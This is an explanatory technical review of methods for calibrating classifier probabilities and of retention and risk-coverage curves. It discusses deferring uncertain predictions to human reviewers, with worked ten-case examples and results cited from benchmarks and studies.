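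| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Cars, ResNet-50 | Reuters, text network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53 | 5.48 | 4.30 | 0.85 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66 | 4.36 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99 | 4.77 | 4.29 | 1.15 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26 | 1.86 | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32 | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.66 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49 | did not converge | 10.50 | 1.58 |

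For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of roughly 1% by chance in a test of this size, so the small difference between temperature scaling and vector scaling means little. Matrix scaling overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

The fitted multipliers in vector scaling were nearly the same for every class, so the researchers concluded that these networks' miscalibration was simple enough to correct with one number. However, histogram binning did better than temperature scaling on the car photographs, and temperature scaling slightly raised an ECE on Reuters that was already below 1%. In the paper's text, the researchers describe temperature scaling as the best method on all the image tasks, but their table contains several exceptions.

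The ECE also does not show how histogram binning changed the predicted classes. Binning raised the error rate of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 27.8% to 34.8%, and that of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 22.3% to 48.1%. Temperature scaling left both error rates unchanged.

### Newer methods

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, argue that even simple problems can need more than a temperature. Suppose a two-class model's logit z follows a bell curve within each class, with means m₁ and m₀, spreads s₁ and s₀, and equally common classes. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds at z are

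ln(s₀/s₁) − (z − m₁)²/(2s₁²) + (z − m₀)²/(2s₀²)

If the spreads are equal, the squared terms in z cancel and the correct map is a straight line, which Platt scaling can fit. Temperature scaling is correct only if that line also passes through zero. If the spreads differ, the correct map is a quadratic curve.

Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling and then fits a full matrix, with penalties that keep the matrix close to one that leaves its input unchanged. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the result stays near temperature scaling when there is little data but can correct errors specific to one class or a pair of classes when there is more.

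In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, structured matrix scaling lowered log loss by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling. Ordinary matrix scaling raised log loss by 0.064. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of structured matrix scaling over temperature scaling depended on the network. The two methods lowered log loss by 0.608 and 0.602 respectively for ResNet-110, and by 0.273 and 0.134 for the small LeNet.

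The original 2017 code for temperature scaling sometimes failed to find the best temperature, and it raised log loss by 0.028 on average in the same experiments. Its developers have since fixed the code.

Huang and colleagues argue that log loss and the Brier score encourage overfitting because they compare each probability with a single outcome. Their method, h-calibration, sorts the predicted probabilities for all cases and classes, slides a window of 200 neighbours along the list, and compares the average probability in each window with how often the events happened. It then makes the differences small by adjusting a map that preserves the order of the classes.

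The researchers who developed h-calibration compared it with 20 other methods on 15 image tasks. On average, it left 17% of the original calibration error, while temperature scaling left 38%. It came first on seven of the tasks. However, the error measures resemble what the algorithm minimises, and the researchers selected the final map using different calibration measures for different tests. The results are therefore strong evidence that h-calibration lowers measured calibration error, but weaker evidence that it improves forecasts overall.

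### Is temperature scaling still a strong baseline?

Berta and colleagues rank methods in CalArena by how much they lower the Brier score. Any such improvement must come from better calibration, and the ranking also penalises maps that discard information. The table gives the average reduction, multiplied by 100. Negative values mean the method made the score worse.

| Method | Tabular data (520 experiments) | Images (20 experiments) | ImageNet (8 experiments) |
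|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 5.17 | too slow |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −10.12 | too slow |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −4.39 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Despite its name, it needs only one network.

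Temperature scaling is still a strong baseline for image networks, especially with many classes, but it is rarely the best method now. Structured matrix scaling beat it on the tabular and image data, and on ImageNet it came third. CalArena comes from the same researchers as structured matrix scaling and did not test h-calibration, so nobody has yet settled which of these two newer methods is better.

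For two-class problems, Platt scaling on logits, quadratic scaling and beta calibration gave the best average results. The last two fit three parameters instead of two. Quadratic scaling adds a squared-logit term to the Platt formula. Beta calibration uses σ(c + a·ln(p) − b·ln(1 − p)), which can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. But on the classical tabular models, no method consistently improved on the original predictions, so a developer should check that a model needs recalibration before applying any method.

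Temperature scaling is a poor choice after class weighting. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 5% of patients, a prediction of 0.5 should become 0.05. But the logit of 0.5 is 0, and dividing 0 by any temperature gives 0, so the prediction stays at 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this because it also shifts the logit.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling did not correct tree ensembles with class weights, which pushed predictions towards both extremes. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models, and Platt scaling also halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models.

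### What binning methods can guarantee

A good benchmark result doesn't promise anything about a new dataset. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, study guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of cases. In the strict version, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that the calibration set produces a map for which every output r satisfies

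|P(Y = 1 | output = r) − r| ≤ ε

The true ECE is then at most ε. A weaker version, marginal calibration, allows some outputs to be off by more than ε but limits how often a new case receives one.

Only methods with a discrete set of outputs can offer such a guarantee with an ε that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Temperature and Platt scaling can give almost every case its own probability, so cases rarely share the same value. Without further assumptions, the true frequency could differ sharply between neighbouring values.

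For bins fixed in advance, the number of cases needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. The chance that the observed frequency in a bin of n cases is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To keep all ten bins within 0.1 with 90% probability, each needs about 265 cases, or 2,650 in total. Keeping them within 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves a guarantee for fixed bins and notes that it can be weak if badly chosen bins leave one nearly empty.

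Equal-mass bins avoid that problem, but their boundaries depend on the calibration data. An earlier proof therefore required splitting the data, with one part used to set the boundaries and the other to estimate the frequencies. With ten bins and both ε and α at 0.1, it required about 17,500 cases for even the marginal guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the split is unnecessary. Once the boundaries are set at observed scores, the cases inside a bin behave like independent draws from that range, so the same data can be used for both steps. In a test on credit defaults with 1,000 calibration cases, 79% of predictions were within 0.05 of the observed frequency, compared with 63% when the researchers split the data.

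These guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so they no longer apply if that distribution changes. For isotonic regression, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites guarantees that also hold for any distribution, but only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

A calibration guarantee doesn't ensure useful forecasts, since the easiest way to satisfy it is to put every case in a single bin, which gives them all the same probability. In CalArena's 832 two-class experiments with classical models, equal-mass histogram binning reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst effect on the Brier score. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE by 0.028 but reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points.

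### Changing the training

Some developers try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing takes a share s of the training target from the correct class and divides it equally among all K classes. If the true probability of a class is q, the output with the lowest expected loss is then (1 − s)·q + s/K. With ten classes and s = 0.1, that output is 0.73 for a class with a true probability of 0.80.

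Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so cases the network already classifies correctly and confidently add little to the total loss. It isn't a proper score. In a two-class problem with γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.80, the expected loss is lowest at an output of about 0.63. Like label smoothing, focal loss helps only if this reduction in confidence roughly matches the network's overconfidence.

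Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels. A picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the network trains on fewer targets that give one class a probability of 1.

Huang and colleagues reviewed training-time methods, among which they count ensembles, and found conflicting evidence, with a dozen papers reporting negative results. They point out that discouraging high confidence is not directly connected to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training-time methods also require retraining the network, while temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second on one that is already trained.

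### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Averaging reduces overconfidence when the networks make different mistakes. If three of five networks give "benign" a probability of 0.98 and the other two give it 0.02, the average is about 0.60.

Averaging also improves the Brier score. For any case, the squared error of the average equals the networks' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The ensemble therefore scores at least as well as its members on average, and the gain is larger when they disagree more.

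However, averaging networks' probabilities can improve the score while making calibration worse. Suppose rain falls on half of all days and two networks rely on independent clues, each of which is right 80% of the time. Each network gives rain a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. When both give 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the true chance of rain is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. When both give 0.2, the true chance is 0.06. Averaging lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13 but raises the ECE from 0 to about 0.10, because the ensemble is underconfident whenever both networks give the same probability.

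In this example, a temperature of about 0.5, fitted to the averaged probabilities, would restore calibration. Recalibrating each network separately would change nothing because each is already calibrated, so the developer has to fit the temperature after averaging.

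## What does a retention curve show?

A clinic that checks its classifier's least certain answers will catch some of the mistakes. A retention curve plots how many mistakes remain as the clinic checks more of the answers, from none to all. The uncertainty scores affect the curve only through their order.

### Building the curve

To draw an error-retention curve, the analyst needs a test set with known answers and an uncertainty score for each prediction. The curve starts at a retention fraction of 1, with the model's ordinary error rate. The analyst then replaces the most uncertain prediction with the correct answer, as if a reviewer had checked it, and recalculates the error rate over the whole dataset. The analyst repeats this with the next most uncertain prediction until none of the model's predictions are left and the error rate is zero.

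Sort the n cases from most to least certain, and let w_i be 1 if prediction i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model keeps its k most certain predictions, the error is

E(k/n) = (w₁ + … + w_k)/n

The denominator is always n, because the deferred cases stay in the dataset as correct answers.

Analysts usually add two reference curves. The first shows the expected error if the uncertainty scores are unrelated to the mistakes. Deferral then removes mistakes only in proportion to the number of cases checked, so a model with an overall error rate of e has an expected error of e·r at retention fraction r, which is a straight line. The second shows the error under a perfect ranking, where every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every right one. This error equals max(0, r − (1 − e)), so it stays at zero until r exceeds the model's accuracy, 1 − e.

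For the ten cases, where predictions 3, 7 and 10 are wrong, the curves are as follows.

| Predictions kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error over all ten cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random order | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

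The first row, read from right to left, shows what happens when a reviewer checks the least certain cases first. Checking case 10 removes a mistake. The model was right on cases 9 and 8, so checking them removes nothing and the curve is flat there. The reviewer has to check eight cases to remove all three mistakes, whereas three would be enough with a perfect ranking.

Suppose the clinic has time to check 20% of its cases. Its error is then the curve's value at a retention fraction of 0.8, which is 0.2. The reviewer checks cases 9 and 10 and corrects one of them, so the error falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Checking two random cases would leave an average error of 0.24, and a perfect ranking would leave 0.1.

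Error falls with deferral even when the scores are useless, so the curve should be compared with the random line. If a reviewer checks half the cases at random, half the mistakes disappear on average. The further the curve is below the random line, the better the scores rank the cases. For the ten cases, the curve is close to the line, and with three predictions kept it is slightly above the line because of the confident mistake on case 3.

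Predictions with equal scores have no order, so the analyst can draw a straight line across their part of the curve, which gives the average over all possible orders. A forecaster who gives every case the same confidence therefore gets the random line, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

### Curves that count only the retained cases

Many papers use a risk-coverage curve instead, which leaves the deferred cases out of the calculation. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases that the model doesn't reject, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. When every mistake counts as 1, selective risk is

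P(kept and wrong) / P(kept)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) averages the losses of the i most certain cases in a test set. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy among the retained cases against the share rejected, so it is a risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed and contains the same information.

| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
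| Error among those kept | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy among those kept | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Unlike the error-retention curve, this curve goes up and down. It jumps when the model keeps a wrong prediction and falls gradually as the model keeps correct ones. Its random reference is a flat line at 0.3, since random deferral doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate.

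Multiplying the retained-only error by the retention fraction gives the error over the whole dataset. With eight predictions kept, that is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this product generalised risk, the probability that the model keeps a case and gets it wrong. In a dataset of N cases, each kept mistake adds 1/N to generalised risk but 1/t to selective risk, where t is the number of cases kept. The mistake on case 3 therefore adds 0.1 to generalised risk whenever the model keeps it, but adds 0.33 to selective risk when only three predictions remain. The left end of a risk-coverage curve depends on very few cases, so chance affects it most.

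Someone relying on answers that nobody checks needs the retained-only error, while someone planning the whole workflow needs the error over all cases, which gives the number of mistakes that get through per thousand patients. The two figures can differ greatly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a classifier of gastrointestinal images was right on 68.3% of all images after a change in resolution, and on 85.2% of the quarter it was most certain about. Its error was therefore 14.8% among the retained images but only 3.7% over the whole set, because the calculation counts reviewers' answers on the other three quarters as correct.

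Average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes remain. In the quarter of images with the lowest uncertainty, the endoscopy model correctly classified 98.5% of the normal images but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the normal images. A clinic that relied on the model alone for these images would still miss almost four in ten of the abnormal ones.

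When the model keeps nearly everything, the two curves almost coincide. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) ranked a language model's answers by the length of its written reasoning, on the assumption that long reasoning signals a hard question. For Qwen3, deferring 7.5% of questions cut the error rate from 3% to 1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would then answer 925 and get about nine wrong, instead of answering all 1,000 and getting 30 wrong. The 75 deferred questions would contain about 21 of the mistakes, compared with about two if they were chosen at random.

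### The Shifts benchmark

Retention curves became more widely known through *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the technology company Yandex and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. *Shifts* contains data for weather prediction, translation from English to Russian, and predicting how vehicles will move. Each test set mixes cases that resemble the training data with cases from new conditions, and the model isn't given labels showing which is which.

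An uncertainty score improves a retention curve only by identifying the model's mistakes, whether the inputs are familiar or unfamiliar. Researchers had usually tested these scores by how well they separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, a post by the Oxford group behind the benchmark, uses two driving examples to explain why this is the wrong test. A model trained in Moscow may do badly in very dense traffic there, and should then be uncertain even though the city is familiar. Some scenes in Tel Aviv look much like Moscow, and the model may handle them well. A score that flagged every Tel Aviv scene and no Moscow scene would detect the new city perfectly, but using it would mean deferring easy cases and keeping hard ones.

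The weather results support this argument. Malinin's team compared five uncertainty scores for the same ensemble, so the predictions were identical and only the order of deferral changed. The scores' ranking at finding mistakes was the exact reverse of their ranking at detecting data from new conditions. Confidence was the best at finding mistakes and the worst at detecting new conditions, with an AUROC of 66.2%. Reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement among the ensemble's members, was the worst at finding mistakes and the best at detecting new conditions, with an AUROC of 83.7%. However, the best and worst scores at finding mistakes were only 1.3 percentage points apart.

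Deferral can also change which model is preferable. On the driving task, one ensemble had a larger average error than another when all predictions were kept (65.2 against 56.7, on a scale derived from log loss). But the same ensemble had a smaller area under its retention curve (10.6 against 15.2) because its uncertainty scores better identified the large errors. Neither ensemble's scores separated new locations and weather from familiar ones much better than chance.

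### F1-retention and the 95% point

Malinin and colleagues cautioned that when all mistakes are about equally bad, as in ordinary classification, an error-retention curve can depend more on how many mistakes the model makes than on how well it ranks them. They therefore added the F1-retention curve, which treats keeping a prediction as a claim that it is acceptable. In classification, acceptable means correct, while for temperature forecasts they accepted errors of up to one degree.

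Precision is the share of kept predictions that are right, and recall is the share of right predictions that the model keeps. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model keeps eight of its ten predictions, six of those eight are right, so precision is 6/8, recall is 6/7, and F1 is 0.80. Keeping all ten gives an F1 of 0.82, and deferring only case 10 gives the highest value, 0.875. With a perfect ranking, F1 would reach 1 when the model keeps only its seven right answers.

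A higher F1 is better on this curve, but it doesn't always mean a lower error. If the model keeps only its two most certain predictions, both are right, but F1 is only 0.44 because the model sent five other correct predictions to the reviewer. F1 is useful when unnecessary deferral is a serious problem, but it would be misleading for a hospital that cares mainly about missed mistakes.

The benchmark also reports F1 at a retention fraction of 0.95, on the premise that a system shouldn't reject more than 5% of its inputs. In the weather task, each model had to choose among nine combinations of cloud and precipitation. The researchers trained each model on about 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild climates between September 2018 and early April 2019, then tested it on 561,105 similar records and 576,626 from snowy and polar climates in May to July. Each single model was a set of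 boosted decision trees, and the ensemble combined ten such models trained from different random seeds.

| | Single model (average) | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar conditions | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy, new conditions | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy, all test data | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| Area under error-retention curve (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| Area under F1-retention curve (higher is better) | 56.25% | 58.22% |
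| F1 at 95% retention | 71.56% | 73.17% |

The ensemble was better on every measure. The researchers ranked the single models' predictions by entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, but ranked the ensemble's by confidence, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. The different rankings made little difference to the result. When the ensemble's predictions were also ranked by entropy, its area under the F1 curve was 57.89%, still above the single model's.

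The published accuracy and F1 figures also determine the error at the 95% point. Deferral lowers the error from 44.5% to about 41% for the single model, and from 42.7% to about 39% for the ensemble. Roughly two thirds of the deferred predictions were wrong for both, so the scores did pick out bad predictions. But deferring 5% of cases can't make a model reliable when it is wrong on more than 40% of them, because even a perfect ranking would remove only five percentage points of error.

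F1 at 95% retention mostly measures accuracy here. With no deferral, F1 would be about 71.4% for the single model and 72.9% for the ensemble, almost the same as in the table.

### When one scan contains millions of predictions

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) extended the benchmark to brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The model classifies every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, as lesion or healthy tissue. To draw the curve, the analyst replaces the model's labels for the most uncertain voxels with the experts' labels and recalculates how well the predicted lesions overlap the true ones.

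A less accurate system could again have the better curve. One baseline ran the same network five times with random parts switched off and averaged the results. On scans from a Lausanne hospital that was not in the training data, averaging lowered the overlap score from 54.4% to 50.1%. But it also lowered the area under the curve of remaining error from 9.7% to 7.9%, which means its measure of uncertainty was more useful.

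Retention curves also depend on the unit of deferral. In *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022) drew curves for 58 patients, first by voxel and then by whole lesion. By voxel, the area under the overlap curve was about 98.5% for the best uncertainty scores, compared with 99.9% for a perfect ranking and 79.7% for a random one. By lesion, random and perfect rankings were only two points apart, at 41.1% and 43.2%.

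Even a perfect ranking of lesions achieves little in this calculation. The reviewer can remove false lesions but never sees the ones the model missed, because they have no prediction and so no uncertainty score. Entropy averaged over the ensemble's members tied for best by voxel but was among the weaker measures by lesion, so a developer who wants reviewers to check whole lesions can't rely on a curve drawn by voxel.

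### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The error-retention curve shows the error of the whole system only if the reviewer is always right. A curve that counts only retained cases doesn't need this assumption, and neither does generalised risk, which counts only the model's mistakes on retained cases.

If the reviewer errs on a share h of the deferred cases, the expected error of the system is

E(r) + h·(1 − r)

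When the clinic keeps five of the ten predictions, the curve gives an error of 0.1. If the reviewer is wrong on 20% of deferred cases, the five deferred cases add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the true error is 0.2.

With this reviewer, checking more predictions can increase the expected error. The expected error is 0.30 if the model keeps all its predictions, 0.18 if it keeps six, 0.16 if it keeps two, and 0.20 if it keeps none. It rises at the end because the model had the last two cases right, while the reviewer gets one in five cases wrong.

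If the reviewer is equally likely to err on every case, the best policy is still to defer the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves this for a reviewer that is a second model. The policy can fail when the reviewer is a specialist. For example, a doctor who knows one kind of tumour well should get the cases of that kind, even if the model is less sure about others.

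Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of deciding whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. According to past labels, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. A simulation with those labels predicted that deferring just 1% of images to volunteers would be more accurate than using either the volunteers or the model alone.

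The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Without any information from the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time. These weren't the volunteers who had made the original labels, and the sample contained more model mistakes than the full set of deferred images, so the fall from 96% isn't all due to difficulty. But when participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Reweighting these figures to the full set of deferred images gives an accuracy of about 60%, barely above the model's own 58% and far below the 100% that a retention curve assumes for the reviewer.

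People's answers also depend on what the system shows them. In the Serengeti experiment, telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. On images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

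Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to deferral in a study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. For some patients, the system withheld its prediction on one or more causes and displayed "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, so the system chose when to defer far more accurately than it could have with a real uncertainty score.

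| Decisions on the causes with withheld or mostly wrong predictions | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments they had caused, but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean the disease was absent, although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't.

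The result is a problem for simulations as well as retention curves. Simulations usually combine a model's predictions with answers people gave without AI, and assume that the same people would answer the same way after a deferral.

A reviewer's error rate can also change with workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation (2026)* cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. If deferring more cases tires the reviewer, h rises as the retention fraction falls, and the left side of the curve is the most optimistic. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the deferral system a record of the reviewer's recent successes and failures so that it can send fewer cases to a reviewer whose accuracy is falling. In their tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, this worked better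 than methods that assume a fixed error rate.

Both methods belong to learning to defer, a field that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Methods in this field choose between model and reviewer by estimating the performance of both. Researchers judge them by the error rate of the human-AI team, which *Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls system error. The developer needs the reviewer's own answers as well as the correct ones, whereas an uncertainty score doesn't require the reviewer's answers. But *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) points out that researchers have often used deferral to evaluate uncertainty scores without studying how useful the scores are for deferral.

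*RSNA's AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation (2025)*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch breast cancer screening study of 41,469 mammography exams. The study used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The model decided the 38% of exams on which it was certain, and two radiologists read each of the rest. This strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam, and recalled almost the same share of women for further tests.

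The radiologists also missed cancers. On the exams about which the model was certain, double reading detected 88.9% of cancers and the model 85.4%. The researchers compared the strategy with ordinary double reading instead of with a reviewer who is always right, so they measured what a screening programme would gain or lose by adopting it. However, the readings came from exams between 2003 and 2018, when no model had deferred exams to the radiologists. Only a prospective trial can establish whether they would read a deferred exam in the same way.

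## Which single number should summarise a retention curve?

Researchers who compare many models or uncertainty scores usually reduce each curve to one number. The common summaries weight the same mistakes differently, so the choice of summary can change which method ranks best.

### Five summaries of ten predictions

The most direct summary is the area under the error-retention curve, which is the error over the whole dataset averaged over all retention fractions. Malinin and colleagues call it R-AUC. Traub and colleagues, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. For the ten cases, joining the eleven points with straight lines gives an area of 0.115.

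The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead averages the error rate among the retained cases over all coverage levels. For the ten cases it is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.22 + 0.30)/10 = 0.201. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have. With three mistakes in ten cases, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.065, so the excess AURC is 0.136. For a large test set with error rate e, the AURC of a perfect ranking is about e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e).

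The prediction rejection ratio measures how much of the possible gain an uncertainty score achieves. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it as the area between the random line and the actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the curve for a perfect ranking. For the ten cases, it is (0.15 − 0.115)/(0.15 − 0.045) = 1/3. A negative value means the score tends to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

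| Summary | Ten cases | Random order | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under error-retention curve | 0.115 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| AURC | 0.201 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| Excess AURC | 0.136 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the last two.

Details of the calculation also affect the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. This method would give 0.206 for the ten cases instead of 0.201. The paper also notes that pooling the predictions of separately calibrated models can give an AURC appreciably different from the average of the models' individual AURCs. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages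 AURC over all possible orders, while *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts each tied pair as half correct in the failure AUROC.

### Separating accuracy from ranking

When every prediction is simply right or wrong, accuracy and failure AUROC together determine the area under the error-retention curve. Take a wrong prediction at position j of n, counting from the most certain. It raises the curve by 1/n from the point where the model keeps j predictions, so it adds

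(n − j + ½)/n²

to the area. The ½ comes from the sloping line that leads up to that point. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the same weights for a curve that measures usefulness instead of error.

The number n − j counts the predictions that are less certain than this mistake. Some of them are right, and each of those forms a pair in the wrong order with the mistake. The others are also wrong. With W wrong and R right predictions, adding up over all the mistakes gives (1 − failure AUROC)·W·R pairs in the wrong order, W(W − 1)/2 pairs of two mistakes, and W/2 from the halves. The last two terms add up to W²/2. Dividing by n² and writing acc for accuracy gives

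area = acc(1 − acc)(1 − failure AUROC) + (1 − acc)²/2

The ten cases have seven pairs in the wrong order and three pairs in which both cases are mistakes, so the area is (7 + 3 + 1.5)/100 = 0.115. The second term of the formula, here 0.045, is the area that would remain with a perfect ranking. The other 0.070 comes from the seven pairs in the wrong order.

The formula for the rejection ratio follows. A random order has an area of (1 − acc)/2 and a perfect one has (1 − acc)²/2, so the largest possible gain is acc(1 − acc)/2. The actual gain is acc(1 − acc)(failure AUROC − ½). Dividing the second by the first gives

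rejection ratio = 2 × failure AUROC − 1

The area therefore combines accuracy and failure AUROC and contains no other information. Near the values for the ten cases, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers the area by about 0.0043, while raising failure AUROC by one point lowers it by 0.0021.

These identities can show where a published improvement came from. In the weather task of the *Shifts* benchmark, the ensemble had an area of 0.164 and an accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 0.180 and 55.5% for a single model. From these figures, the failure AUROC was about 0.70 for the ensemble and 0.67 for the single model. The gain in accuracy alone would have lowered the area to about 0.171, so a little over half of the improvement came from accuracy and the rest from better ranking. Part of the better ranking may reflect the different uncertainty scores used for the two systems.

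Very different models can have nearly the same area. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), an ordinary network misclassified 30.4% of the CIFAR-100 photographs and had a rejection ratio of 0.725. A prior network, a single network designed to imitate an ensemble's uncertainty, misclassified 28.0% and had a ratio of 0.637. The identities give areas of about 0.075 and 0.076. The prior network makes fewer mistakes when it keeps every prediction, so the curves must cross for the areas to be this close. A user who defers enough cases would therefore do better with the ordinary network.

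### What ranking measures leave out

Failure AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse. Suppose the classifier in the ten-case example had also been wrong on cases 8 and 9. Accuracy would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, but failure AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, because the new mistakes are among the least certain predictions. Excess AURC would also improve, falling from 0.136 to 0.078, but the area under the error-retention curve would get worse, rising from 0.115 to 0.155.

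Geifman and colleagues intended excess AURC to allow comparisons across problems, but it still depends on accuracy. In a large test set, a useless uncertainty score has an excess AURC of −(1 − e)·ln(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate. This is 0.25 at an error rate of 30% and 0.05 at 5%, so the useless score looks five times better on the more accurate model. Dividing by the largest possible gain, as the rejection ratio does, removes this problem.

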